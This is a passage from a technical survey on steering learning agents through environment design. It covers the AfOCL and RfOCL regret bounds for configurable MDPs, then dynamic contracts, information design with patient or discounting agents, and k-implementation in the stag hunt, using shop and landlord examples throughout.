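A bandit player needs extra knowledge to achieve bounded regret. *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (2018) considers options whose average payoffs all depend on one hidden parameter. Regret can stay bounded only if knowing the best option's average payoff is enough to rule out every other option; otherwise, logarithmic regret is unavoidable. In AfOCL, the designer instead avoids rechecking because it sees the agent's action exactly, and under the theorem's assumptions, seeing it once is enough.

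### Ties and agents that randomise

In his 2020 master's thesis, *Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, Concetti proved bounded regret for agents that always take the same action in the same situation. He expected AfOCL's regret to grow logarithmically if the agent randomised. Ramponi, Concetti and colleagues then proved that it stays bounded if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour.

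An optimal agent randomises only between actions that are equally good for it. Under strong Stackelberg tie-breaking, those actions must also be equally good for the designer, because otherwise the agent would always choose the one the designer prefers. The designer can therefore record the first action it sees, assume the agent always takes it, and still calculate the right value.

Treating the agent's first recorded choices as its fixed policy slows learning, and $\rho$ measures by how much. Suppose a customer picks at random from ten equally good aisles. The owner records the first choice and calculates as if the customer always went there, but the customer returns to that aisle in only one episode out of ten, so the owner takes ten times as long to learn what the customer does further along it. Formally, each state and step has a ratio of how often the recorded policy would reach that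 state at that step to how often the real policy does. $\rho$ is the expected value of the largest such ratio, in the suboptimal configuration where that expected value is highest, and it is at most $SH$.

If the agent doesn't break ties this way, AfOCL can fail badly. Suppose a customer in the best layout is indifferent between left and right and chooses by coin flip. A left turn earns the owner 1 and a right turn earns 0, so the layout is worth 0.5. The only other layout is worth 0.3. Half the time, the first customer turns right, and the owner then values the best layout at 0 and never uses it again, losing 0.2 per episode on average. UCB1 would recover from this, but AfOCL uses the UCB1 index only to lower values that are too high, so it never corrects one that is too low.

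Inconsistent tie-breaking is more of a problem than hostile tie-breaking. The guarantee still holds if the agent always breaks ties against the designer, because that rule is deterministic. In other settings, random tie-breaking can even help. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a leader infers an unknown shared reward from its partner's best responses. Under a condition on the rewards, if a mistaken belief leads to a bad joint policy, the partner might give some response that is inconsistent with that belief. A partner that breaks ties at random will eventually give that response, so the leader's average regret tends to zero.

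### RfOCL: ruling out actions the designer has never seen

With AfOCL, what the designer learns in one configuration doesn't carry over to the others. An owner who has watched customers avoid the snacks in nine layouts will still start with the most hopeful assumption about the tenth. But the agent's reward is the same in all of them. Reward-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning, or RfOCL, uses the noisy reward measurements to connect them:

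1. For each state, average the measurements from all configurations and put a confidence interval around the average: $$\hat r_A(s) \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SHk^2)}{2N(s)}}$$ where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far.
2. For each configuration, calculate the agent's highest possible Q-values by setting every reward to the top of its interval, and the lowest possible ones by setting every reward to the bottom.
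3. Rule out an action if its highest possible Q-value is below the lowest possible Q-value of some other action.
4. Where the designer has already seen the agent act in this configuration, keep the observed action instead. Then choose a configuration as in AfOCL.

Suppose the shop has a third layout, C, where a left turn leads to the snacks with probability 0.8 and a right turn with probability 0.2. An owner using AfOCL has to try C once, because 0.8 is more than layout B's 0.5, and loses 0.3 by doing so. An owner using RfOCL who has learned that customers prefer the checkout could rule out the left turn before trying C.

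In this small shop, however, the measurements come too late to help. If the checkout is worth 0.9 to the customer and the snack aisle 0.1, an owner who stays with layout B needs about 800 episodes before the intervals are narrow enough to rule out the left turn. An owner using RfOCL would have tried layout C long before then. Part of the delay comes from the rule in step 3, which includes the uncertainty about the reward at the entrance even though that reward is the same for both actions. The measurements help more when there are many configurations and states, because each one counts towards all of them.

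### RfOCL's bound and the minimum visitation probability

RfOCL keeps both of AfOCL's guarantees and adds a third. Its expected regret is also at most of the order of

$$\bar K \Delta + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest of the gaps $\Delta_i$, and $\bar K$ is the number of episodes after which the designer can predict the agent's best response in every configuration. The second term, about 3.3, allows for the chance that a confidence interval misses the true reward or that the agent visits a state unusually rarely. $\bar K$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

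$$\bar K \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left( \frac{H^2S^2 \ln(2SH\bar K^2)}{\Delta_Q^2} + \sqrt{\frac{\bar K - 1}{2}\ln(SH\bar K^2)} \right)$$

Here $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest positive difference between the Q-values of the agent's best action and any other action, across all configurations, states and steps.

In every configuration, the agent's best response must reach every state at some step with at least a minimum visitation probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the designer may never measure some of the rewards it needs. Ramponi and colleagues note that the designer can enforce this condition because it controls the transitions. That may be easy in a simulation, but a shopkeeper with a few fixed layouts can't ensure that every customer sometimes visits every aisle.

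The number of configurations $M$ doesn't appear in this bound, which Ramponi and colleagues present as its main advantage. But $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta_Q$ are minimums over the whole list, so a longer list can make both of them smaller. In the simplified version of the grid from the first section, an obstacle blocks the agent with probability $q$ and all other moves succeed. There, $\Delta_Q$ is 0.1 of a step if the designer can set $q$ to any multiple of 0.1, and 0.01 of a step if it can use any multiple of 0.01. The finer list raises the bound more than a hundredfold, because the bound depends on the square of $\Delta_Q$. The designer doesn't need to predict every near-tie from the rewards, since it can also try a configuration and observe the result.

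### What the experiments found

Ramponi and colleagues compared the two algorithms with UCB1 in simulations, running each experiment 50 times. The first experiment used the 9-state grid, a horizon of 10 steps and evenly spaced values of $q$. The agent chose randomly between equally good routes, and its moves failed 10% of the time.

| Environment | Configurations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, randomising agent | 10 and 30 | Regret levelled off for AfOCL and RfOCL but not for UCB1; RfOCL stopped using worse configurations within 500 episodes |
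| Grid, deterministic agent | 10, 30, 100 and 200 | RfOCL levelled off every time; AfOCL had not done so after 5,000 episodes with 200 configurations |
| Grid, some states never visited | 3 | AfOCL and RfOCL performed almost identically, and both beat UCB1 |
| Student and teacher | 40, 60 and 100 | Both beat UCB1; RfOCL's lead over AfOCL grew with the number of configurations |
| Market | 10 | Both beat UCB1 and performed similarly |

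The third experiment deliberately broke the minimum-visitation condition. RfOCL lost its advantage, as the theory suggests, but did no worse than AfOCL.

In the student–teacher environment, a teacher sets exercises one at a time and the student decides whether to answer each one. If the student declines, the next exercise is usually easier. The configurations differ in which exercise tends to follow an answer. The teacher and the student disagree about which exercises are hard, and the student's difficulty ranking changed from run to run.

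The market environment is the closest to the supermarket example. A customer wants one product, and the owner wants the customer to pass all three on display. The simulated owner chose among ten randomly generated transition models instead of moving shelves, so the experiment provides little evidence about real shop layouts.

UCB1 is also a weak baseline in its textbook form, because its index assumes that returns can fall anywhere between 0 and $H$. With a horizon of 10 and a gap of 1, its standard guarantee limits each worse configuration to about 6,000 uses, which is more than the 2,000 episodes in the experiment. Some of the difference in the plots therefore comes from UCB1 exploring more than it needs to. Ramponi and colleagues also tested a tuned version of UCB1 on the grid with 10 and 30 configurations. Its regret kept growing while that of their own algorithms levelled off, which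 is better evidence that watching the agent's actions helps.

### How much the theorems explain

The bounds are far too large to predict these results. With 10 configurations, a horizon of 10 and 9 states, $MH^3S^2$ is 810,000. The proof's constant of 3 raises the bound to 2.43 million, and $\rho$ could multiply that by up to 90 because the agent randomised. A designer can lose at most 10 per episode, or 20,000 over 2,000 episodes, and the plotted regret is in the hundreds.

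At this scale, the logarithmic part of AfOCL's bound is much smaller than the bounded part. Ignoring constants, if each of the nine worse configurations had a gap of 1, the logarithmic part would exceed the bounded part only after $e^{900}$ episodes, a number with 391 digits.

The bound is too large partly because the proof adds up the waiting times for all 90 combinations of state and step, although the designer looks for all of them at once. If the agent doesn't randomise, the expected wait for the last of the 90 is at most about 5.5 times the longest individual wait, rather than 90 times. With that figure, the bound for the 10 configurations falls to about 99,000, which is still five times the most the designer could lose.

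RfOCL's bound is also loose. Even with generous values of 0.1 for $\varepsilon$ and 1 for $\Delta_Q$, $\bar K$ is about 2.9 million episodes, but in the experiment the designer stopped using worse configurations within 500 episodes.

The theorem is still useful because readers can't tell from a plot whether regret is bounded or growing logarithmically at a very slow rate. It shows that the designer's losses eventually stop, and the experiments give some idea of when. In Concetti's runs with a deterministic agent, AfOCL's regret levelled off after about 2,000 episodes with 10 configurations and 3,000 with 30. That is 100–200 episodes per configuration, which is easy for a website but impractical for a shop that changes its layout once a month.

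### The cost of changing the configuration

These regret figures exclude the cost of moving the shelves. Ramponi and colleagues expect that including it would complicate the problem, as switching costs do in bandits.

AfOCL's optimistic values limit how often the designer changes configuration, because a configuration's value changes only when the agent reaches some state at some step for the first time in that configuration. There are $MSH$ such first times, so a designer who relies on the optimistic values alone changes configuration at most $MSH$ times. If each change has a fixed cost, the total cost of changes stays bounded. On the grid with 10 configurations, the limit is 900 changes, which would be far too many for a real shop but is a worst case. The UCB1 index can cause further changes, and a designer using UCB1 alone would keep switching forever.

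The designer can also use the optimistic value to tell when a trial can't recover its cost. Suppose the current layout earns 0.5 per episode, an untried one could earn at most 0.6, and moving the shelves costs 20. Even in the best case, the owner needs 200 more episodes to recover the cost. With fewer left, the owner should keep the current layout. AfOCL has no such rule and would try the new layout even in the last episode.

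### Wrong models and changing customers

Both algorithms require the correct transition model for every configuration. If an owner's model slightly underrates the best layout, that layout's calculated value may fall below another's, and the owner may abandon it for good. The UCB1 index doesn't help because it can only lower values. A single mistake by the agent the first time it reaches an important state can have the same effect, like the tenant's mistaken refusal in the previous section. A designer who doubts the model or the agent could use UCB1 instead, since it needs neither a model nor a consistent agent.

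Customers also differ, but an owner using AfOCL would record the first customer's route and expect everyone else to take it. If customers arrive at random from a fixed population, each layout has a fixed average return, so UCB1's logarithmic guarantee still holds.

Having only a short list of configurations makes this problem much easier. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a leader who faces a randomly drawn type of follower each round and knows nothing about the possible types. The leader can choose any probabilities for its own actions, so it has infinitely many options and cannot test them one by one. They prove that if the leader sees only the follower's action, no method can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, regret of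 about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds is possible. A shop might get that information from a loyalty card that identifies the kind of customer.

A single agent that always responds optimally can also be hard to learn from. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) consider a follower who knows the true rewards and shares the leader's goal. The number of rounds the leader needs can range from constant to exponential, depending on how the rewards are structured.

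### Work since 2021

Few papers have extended AfOCL and RfOCL directly. Some later work on configurable MDPs returns to cases where the designer and the agent share a goal, as in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024), or where the agent configures its own environment, as in the two-level model of Lu and colleagues. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies regret when the follower's preferences are unknown, but its leader influences the follower by choosing its own actions in each state, not by picking a transition model.

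The main progress has been in relaxing the restriction to a finite list. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, including Ramponi, 2024) lets the designer adjust continuous settings that affect rewards, transitions and starting states, and allows for many agents with different preferences. However, it gives up the regret guarantee. Its method converges to a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the best design overall. According to Kusaka and colleagues, the method also needs to know the agent's true reward function.

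Kusaka and colleagues remove that requirement by inferring the reward from the agent's behaviour. This could also address one of RfOCL's weaknesses, since a website's owner can see what visitors click on but can rarely measure how much they enjoyed each page. Concetti had suggested the same approach. However, behaviour in one environment isn't enough to distinguish the true reward from a version with potential-based shaping added. The shaping was calculated for that environment's transitions, so the two versions can give different predictions once the designer changes the transitions.

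The designer can learn the agent's reward by experimenting with different configurations. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, combining estimates from sufficiently different configurations recovers it up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In a simulated building with eight zones, the designer set the insulation and airflow while the agent ran the heating and cooling. Combining estimates from many configurations led to a much better design than using a single estimate made at the start. RfOCL would also need a reliable margin of error for each state's reward, which Concetti proposed to get by repeating the estimate on different subsets of the data.

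### An agent that has already finished learning

All the episode counts for AfOCL and RfOCL start after the agent has found its best response. As Concetti points out, the designer has to wait for the agent to learn each new configuration before judging the result. If a customer needs 20 visits to get used to a new layout, trying ten layouts adds 200 visits that the regret formula doesn't include, and the owner may lose money during all of them. An owner who uses AfOCL without waiting could do even worse, because they could record a confused customer's first turn as a permanent habit.

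## Steering one agent that is still learning or looks ahead

A confused customer will usually settle into a good route eventually. Until then, the owner needs a rough idea of how often the customer will go the wrong way and whether to keep adjusting the layout. Waiting doesn't help with the customers who work out what the owner is doing and act accordingly.

### Fixing the environment and waiting

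The simplest plan is to change the environment once and let the agent learn. Rakhsha and colleagues calculate how often the agent will depart from the target policy along the way. Their designer starts from a modified environment, built by the methods described earlier, in which the target policy $\pi_T$ earns at least $\varepsilon$ more per step than any other policy. The designer doesn't need to know how the agent learns, only how fast its regret grows. This agent acts continuously instead of in episodes, so its regret after $T$ steps is

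$$R_A(T) = \rho(\pi_T)\,T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

where $\rho(\pi_T)$ is the target policy's average reward and $r_t$ is the reward the agent actually received.

The bound follows from how much value the agent loses by departing from the target. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ to an agent that follows the target, measured relative to the average reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ once and then returning to the target. As before, a neighbouring policy differs from the target in one state $s$, and its shortfall in score is $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ multiplied by the share of time it spends in $s$. That shortfall is at least $\varepsilon$, so every off-target action reduces the agent's value by at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$, where the peak visitation $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of these shares over all states and unwanted actions.

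The definition of $Q$ also gives the agent's expected shortfall at each step:

$$\rho(\pi_T) - r_t = \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big] + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When we add these up over $T$ steps, the last two terms cancel except at the start and the end, as the potentials did in reward shaping. The term in brackets is zero for a target action and at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$ for any other. So the expected share of off-target actions is at most

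$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\, T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_A(T)] + 2\max_s |V(s)|\Big)$$

Suppose the peak visitation is 0.5, the margin is 0.1 and the agent's regret is $50\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring the value term, the bound is $250/\sqrt{T}$.

| Steps | Largest possible off-target share | Largest possible number of off-target actions |
|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 100% | 62,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 250,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.5% | 2,500,000 |

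Before 62,500 steps the bound is uninformative. After that, cutting the share of off-target actions to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps, and their total number keeps rising. The value term adds only 0.1 percentage points at a million steps if no value is larger than 100. Doubling the margin would halve the bound, but the designer would have to change the environment more.

For agents that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count the steps on which the agent takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If "near-optimal" means within $\varepsilon$ of the best, only the target policy is near-optimal, so dividing this count by $T$ gives the off-target share.

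They tested both cases on a chain of four states and a navigation task with nine states. One agent used UCRL, an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time, and its share of off-target actions kept falling. The other used Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, and its share levelled off because it never stopped trying other actions. A designer who wants full compliance should therefore check that the agent's exploration fades.

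### Changing only the unwanted actions

A designer who pays for each intervention also has to consider which actions to change. An earlier example had a wanted action, an unwanted action that paid 3 more, and two designs that made them equally good for the agent. Changing both actions cost 5.6 in total, while changing only the unwanted one cost 7.3. That comparison suits a designer who pays for the whole design once. If the designer pays whenever the agent uses an altered action, the costs look different:

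| Design | Cost when the agent complies | Cost when it doesn't | Average cost, 25% off target | Average cost, 2.5% off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change both actions | 1 | 4.6 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| Change only the unwanted action | 0 | 7.3 | 1.83 | 0.18 |

Changing only the unwanted action becomes cheaper once the agent complies more than about 73% of the time. (A real designer would add a little to both designs to create a margin.)

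More generally, if the designer leaves the target's actions unchanged, the designer's average cost is at most the largest cost of changing any one action multiplied by the share of steps on which the agent is off target. When the agent's regret grows more slowly than time, that share and the average cost both tend to zero. If the designer has altered a target action, however, it incurs a cost each time the agent uses that action, even after the agent is fully trained. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, the total cost of such designs grew linearly over time.

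None of this applies to a shopkeeper who moves a shelf, because moving it takes the same effort whichever way customers walk. It matters more if the designer intervenes in person each time, like a shop assistant who redirects people.

### When the environment reacts to the agent

The bound requires the modified environment to stay fixed while the agent learns. Changing the environment in response to the agent's progress can make it impossible for any agent to keep its regret low.

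Suppose an agent walks down a left or a right corridor in each episode and wins a prize if the door at the end is unlocked. The designer waits until the agent has entered a corridor, then locks the door there and unlocks the other one, so the agent never wins. Because one door is unlocked in every episode, either "always left" or "always right" would have found an unlocked door at least half the time. After 1,000 episodes, the agent's regret is at least 500 prizes, even if it chose its corridors at random.

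Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2018), in *Relax but stay in control*, describe the same problem for costs that depend on where the agent has been, and credit Yu and colleagues with the original counterexample. The bound on off-target actions then stops being useful to the designer, because with a regret of $0.5T$ and the earlier numbers, it only limits their share to 250%.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary regret is calculated as if the environment would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did. "Always left" would not really have won those prizes, because the designer would have locked the left door every time. Policy regret accounts for how the environment would have responded to the alternative. Ordinary regret can also understate how much the learner has lost. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives an example in which an opponent looks only at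 the learner's first policy and then keeps rewards low forever. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because no policy could do better in the resulting environment. Its policy regret grows linearly, because a different first policy would have led to a better environment.

Transitions can defeat a learner even if they don't react to it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, use an environment like a combination lock. The agent makes $H$ two-way choices and earns a reward only if all of them are right. The correct rule never changes, but the environment randomly relabels the intermediate states in each episode, so they give no clue about which choices were correct. The agent has to guess the whole combination, and over $K$ episodes its regret is at least of the order of

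$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}$$

With 20 choices, regret can grow linearly for about a million episodes. Tian and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows like $K^{2/3}$ when measured against a lower standard, the reward an agent could secure against the worst possible opponent. This bound is useful protection for the agent, but a designer can't infer from it whether the agent will follow the target policy.

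An agent can still learn under some kinds of adjustment. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) gives an algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ when the transitions change without reacting to the agent. The agent sees each transition model after acting under it, and the environment must mix quickly, so that an early mistake soon stops affecting where the agent is. The combination lock lacks this property, because one wrong choice ruins the episode.

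Small changes to the transitions also do limited harm. The algorithm in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) has regret of about $\sqrt{T} + C$, where $C$ measures how much the transitions change in total. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, so changes totaling a few hundred would make little difference to the bound.

The designer could instead restrict large changes to a few steps. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study episodes in which the transitions can change arbitrarily at $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps and stay fixed at the rest. Even one such step upsets standard methods, because the same policy may reach a state often in one episode and rarely in the next. Schlisselberg and colleagues solve this by keeping separate records for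 each way the changeable steps could turn out. If those steps are consecutive, regret is about

$$\sqrt{H^2 K (SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With nine states and four actions, each extra changeable step multiplies the bound by 6. The agent can still learn, but a designer who wants it to learn soon should keep that number very small. The agent also has to know which steps can change. Without that knowledge, the guarantee weakens to $K^{2/3}$.

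### Contracts that stop paying

A designer who knows how an agent learns can sometimes do better by changing the design over time than by keeping any one design fixed. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows this for contracts that pay the agent a percentage of the value it produces.

Their example fits a salesperson with three levels of effort, where each sale is worth 1 to the owner:

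| Effort | Cost to the salesperson | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

A share just above 1/3 induces moderate effort, and a share just above 2/3 induces full effort. In both cases the owner keeps about 1/3 per round, and no fixed share leaves the owner with more.

Suppose the relationship lasts 1,200 rounds and the owner pays 2/3 for the first 600, then nothing. During the paid half, the salesperson makes full effort and gains 1/6 per round, or 100 in total. Moderate effort would also have gained 100. Once payment stops, each round subtracts 1/2 from the total for full effort and 1/6 from the total for moderate effort. A salesperson who compares these totals drops to moderate effort at once. No effort has a total of zero, and the total for moderate effort takes another 600 rounds to fall that low, so the salesperson keeps working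 unpaid until the end.

| Contract | Owner's total | Salesperson's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 throughout | 400 | 0 |
| 2/3 throughout | 400 | 200 |
| 2/3 for 600 rounds, then nothing | 500 | 0 |

The salesperson has no regret in the technical sense, because no single level of effort would have earned more than zero over the whole period. The owner's regret, measured against the best fixed contract, is −100.

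Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this pattern is optimal when the designer uses linear contracts and the agent is "mean-based", meaning it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Several common learning algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which chooses actions with higher past payoffs more often. The designer can efficiently calculate which share to offer and when to stop. The pattern is also optimal for more complicated payment schedules if the designer only scales one schedule up and down. Without that restriction, another sequence may be better.

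The agent doesn't always lose from this. In the example, the salesperson does as well as under a fixed share of 1/3, though worse than under 2/3. Guruganesh and colleagues show that in a substantial set of problems both sides do better than under the best fixed contract, and that there is no limit to how much better. A designer who expects unpaid work later can find it worthwhile to offer a generous share at the start.

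An agent can protect itself with a stricter learning rule that keeps its swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. In the example, replacing moderate effort with none would have saved the salesperson 100. An agent with low swap regret would stop working soon after the payments stopped, and the designer can't earn appreciably more from it by changing the contract over time than by using the best fixed contract.

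The designer also has to know when the relationship will end. If it ended after 600 rounds, the owner would have 200, the same as under a fixed contract. If it lasted 12,000 rounds and the owner went back to paying 1/3 after the first 1,200, the extra 100 would be a small part of a total of about 4,000. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. The result is probably a better guide to learning software than to people, because most salespeople would quit well before working 600 rounds without pay.

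### Steering a learner whose payoffs are unknown

In the contract example, the owner knew what effort cost. Zhang and colleagues prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a designer who knows only that the agent is no-regret can't be sure of steering it. This holds even if the designer has narrowed the agent's payoffs to two possibilities.

The landlord in the earlier example pays £20 for a week of full heating and faces a tenant whose minimum price for accepting the lower setting is either £2 or £10. The landlord must offer at least £10 in almost every week to have low regret against a £10 tenant. A £2 tenant can therefore pretend to be a £10 tenant by refusing all lower offers. Each refusal costs the tenant at most £8, and there are few refusals, so the tenant's average regret still tends to zero. The landlord sees the same behaviour as from a real £10 tenant and overpays by £8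 a week forever. If the landlord made enough low offers to expose the pretence, they would lose too much against a real £10 tenant.

The term "no-regret" is broad enough to include agents that behave this way, so the argument doesn't require the tenant to be cunning. Steering becomes possible again when the designer knows more about how the agent learns, and Zhang and colleagues give two examples.

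In one setting, the agent has two actions and always adjusts its behaviour in a direction that raises its payoff. The designer can learn which action the agent prefers by keeping its own strategy fixed and observing which action the agent shifts towards. By repeating this with different strategies, the designer can narrow down the point where the agent's preference switches.

In the other case, the agent uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights. The designer knows the step size and the regulariser (the function that determines how a payoff difference changes the action probabilities), and can therefore calculate the payoff difference from the size of each shift. With multiplicative weights and a step size of 0.1, if the odds between two actions move from 1:1 to 1.05:1, the difference is $\ln(1.05)/0.1$, or about 0.49. Real observations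 are noisy, so the designer has to average over many of them.

The designer doesn't need to know the exact payoffs. It can estimate them in a small part of the available time, then commit to a strategy that would work even if the estimates were slightly wrong. The environment stays fixed from then on, and the agent's own learning leads it to the behavior the designer wants.

The margin involves the same trade-off as before. Suppose the designer loses $\delta$ per round from a margin of $\delta$ and at most 1 per off-target round, and the agent's regret is $\sqrt{T}$. The agent can then go off target in at most $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ rounds. Over 100 million rounds with a margin of 0.01, the designer loses a million from the margin and at most another million from off-target rounds, about 2% of the total at stake. A margin ten times larger or smaller would make the combined loss about five times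 as high.

### Agents that learn their own rewards while being paid

Some agents don't yet know what they want. A patient starting a new drug has to discover how bad the side effects are, and may refuse a payment today that they would accept next month. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) extend their earlier work on incentives for visible actions to this case in *When the Agent Learns Too*. In one of their examples, a utility pays a company to make battery capacity available from homes and electric cars, and neither side knows in advance how profitable the arrangement will be.

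The designer sees which action the agent chooses but not the reward the agent gets from it. Since the agent is still experimenting, some choices are mistakes, and there may be no set of rewards that explains them all. The designer therefore looks for the rewards that conflict least with the observed choices, which it can find with a linear program.

Suppose a patient refuses £8 in the first week, then accepts £7 once and £6 twice, and refuses £5. No threshold fits all five answers. If we measure each conflict by the difference in pounds between the offer and the threshold, a threshold of £6 gives the smallest total, £2, all from the first refusal.

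As in Dogan and colleagues' earlier method, the designer occasionally makes random offers to keep learning. They prove that the designer's regret grows more slowly than time. Regret is measured against a designer who knows everyone's average rewards from the start, so it includes losses caused by the agent's experiments as well as the designer's own.

The proof applies to any learning algorithm that limits how often the agent fails to choose its true best action, given the incentives on offer. Dogan and colleagues show that a simple agent meets this condition if it usually picks the action that looks best and tries others at random. The condition is reasonable for an agent that is honestly finding out what it likes, but it would exclude a patient who keeps refusing in order to get a better offer.

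### Agents that look ahead

A far-sighted agent considers how its current choice will affect what it is offered later. Researchers have studied this closely in information design, where the designer influences the agent by choosing what to tell it.

The shop in the earlier example could recommend every suitable product and three-sevenths of the unsuitable ones because the customer believed that 30% of products were suitable. If the customer believed only 20% were, the shop could recommend at most a quarter of the unsuitable ones before the customer stopped following its recommendations. A shop that doesn't know the customer's belief can try a recommendation rule and see whether the customer buys.

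Li and Lin (2025), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, study this problem with a new customer in every period, so no customer has a reason to mislead the shop. The shop can halve the range of possible beliefs with each test, as the landlord did with the tenant's threshold. The shop's regret grows like $\log T$, and no method can do better in general. If the customer has only two actions, such as buying or not buying, the rate improves to $\log\log T$. The shop can then approach the limit from the cautious side, because a slightly too cautious rule loses only a little, while one that is too bold loses the sale.

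A returning customer may refuse to buy in order to get more honest recommendations later. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, prove that if the customer values the distant future as much as today, the regret of whoever designs the recommendations grows linearly in the worst case, whatever method they use.

Their proof reduces the repeated problem to a single choice. A fully patient customer can choose a belief at the outset and act in every period as if they held it. The designer's method therefore works like a menu from which the customer picks the item they like best. In the problems that Li and Lin construct, the menu is equivalent to a price list for a buyer whose valuation is private. Any price list turns some buyers away or charges others less than they would have paid. If a sale is worth 1, the designer loses at least 1/16 per period in the worst case, or at least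 100 over 1,600 periods.

Customers who discount the future are easier to learn from. If a reward one period later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, the designer's worst-case regret is at least of the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ over a long period, but it no longer has to grow linearly. Li and Lin's method takes advantage of this impatience by waiting before it uses an answer:

1. Choose a recommendation rule that splits the remaining range of beliefs.
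2. Keep using the rule until the recommendation that tests the customer's belief first occurs, and record the response.
3. Keep the same rule for another $m$ periods and ignore everything the customer does.
4. Use the recorded response to narrow the range, then repeat.

Because of Step 3, a misleading response makes the customer worse off now and brings no benefit until much later. Ignoring the later responses matters too, because one given near the end of the wait would otherwise take effect almost immediately. After the search, the designer adds a safety margin to its recommendations to allow for any remaining error.

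We can apply the same idea to the tenant who would accept £5.30 but refuses £8 to get a better offer. The refusal costs the tenant £2.70. Suppose a successful bluff would raise the payment by £6 a week from the end of the wait onwards. In today's terms, that is worth

$$\frac{6\,\gamma^{m+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the landlord needs a wait long enough to bring it below £2.70.

| Weekly discount factor $\gamma$ | Shortest wait that makes bluffing unprofitable |
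|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| 0.9 | 29 weeks |
| 0.99 | 537 weeks |
| 1 | No wait is long enough |

The tenant may still bluff when an offer is slightly above the threshold, because refusing it costs very little. The landlord's estimate will then be slightly wrong, and a longer wait reduces the error. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a wait of 60 weeks, the tenant gains from bluffing only if the offer is within about 10 pence of the threshold.

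Li and Lin's designer needs about $\log T$ tests and waits about $\log T$ periods after each, so its regret grows like $\log^2 T$. It achieves the same rate against a stronger benchmark, a designer who knows the customer's belief and can also threaten to withhold future information if the customer ignores its recommendations. The guarantee assumes that the designer is fully patient, knows the customer's payoffs and discount factor, and knows a lower bound on the probability the customer assigns to each state.

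The waiting times could be a serious obstacle in practice. To find the tenant's threshold to within about 10 pence, the landlord would need eight offers with a 60-week wait after each, which would take more than nine years. Making offers daily instead of weekly would lengthen the waits. The tenant would be just as patient, but a bluff would cost only a day's payment instead of a week's, so the 29-week wait in the table would grow to about 47 weeks.

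## Steering several learning agents at once

When several agents share an environment, each one's best action depends on what the others do. This can help the designer, because some good outcomes sustain themselves once the agents reach them, so the designer only has to provide incentives until then.

### A promise that costs nothing once it works

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use a standard example called the stag hunt. Two agents each choose between hunting and gathering, and receive these rewards:

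| | The other agent hunts | The other agent gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

Hunting together is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Gathering together is also a Nash equilibrium, although it leaves both agents worse off. Hunting yields more reward than gathering only if the other agent hunts more than two-thirds of the time. If both agents start out hunting less often than that, and learn from their rewards, they will drift towards gathering.

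Suppose the designer promises 3 to any agent that hunts alone. Hunting is then worth 1 more than gathering, whatever the other agent does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant action. Any promise above 2 would also make hunting dominant. Once both agents hunt, neither hunts alone, so the designer pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such promises in 2004 under the name "k-implementation", where $k$ is the amount the designer ends up paying. An equilibrium of a one-shot game can be implemented with $k = 0$ if no agent randomises. No other combination of actions can, because at least one agent would gain by switching actions while the rest kept theirs, and the designer would have to pay that agent not to switch.

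The designer still has to be able to pay what was promised. Two agents who reason about the offer and believe it will both hunt immediately, and the designer will pay nothing. Trial-and-error agents will sometimes hunt alone during learning, and the designer will have to pay them.

### The steering problem

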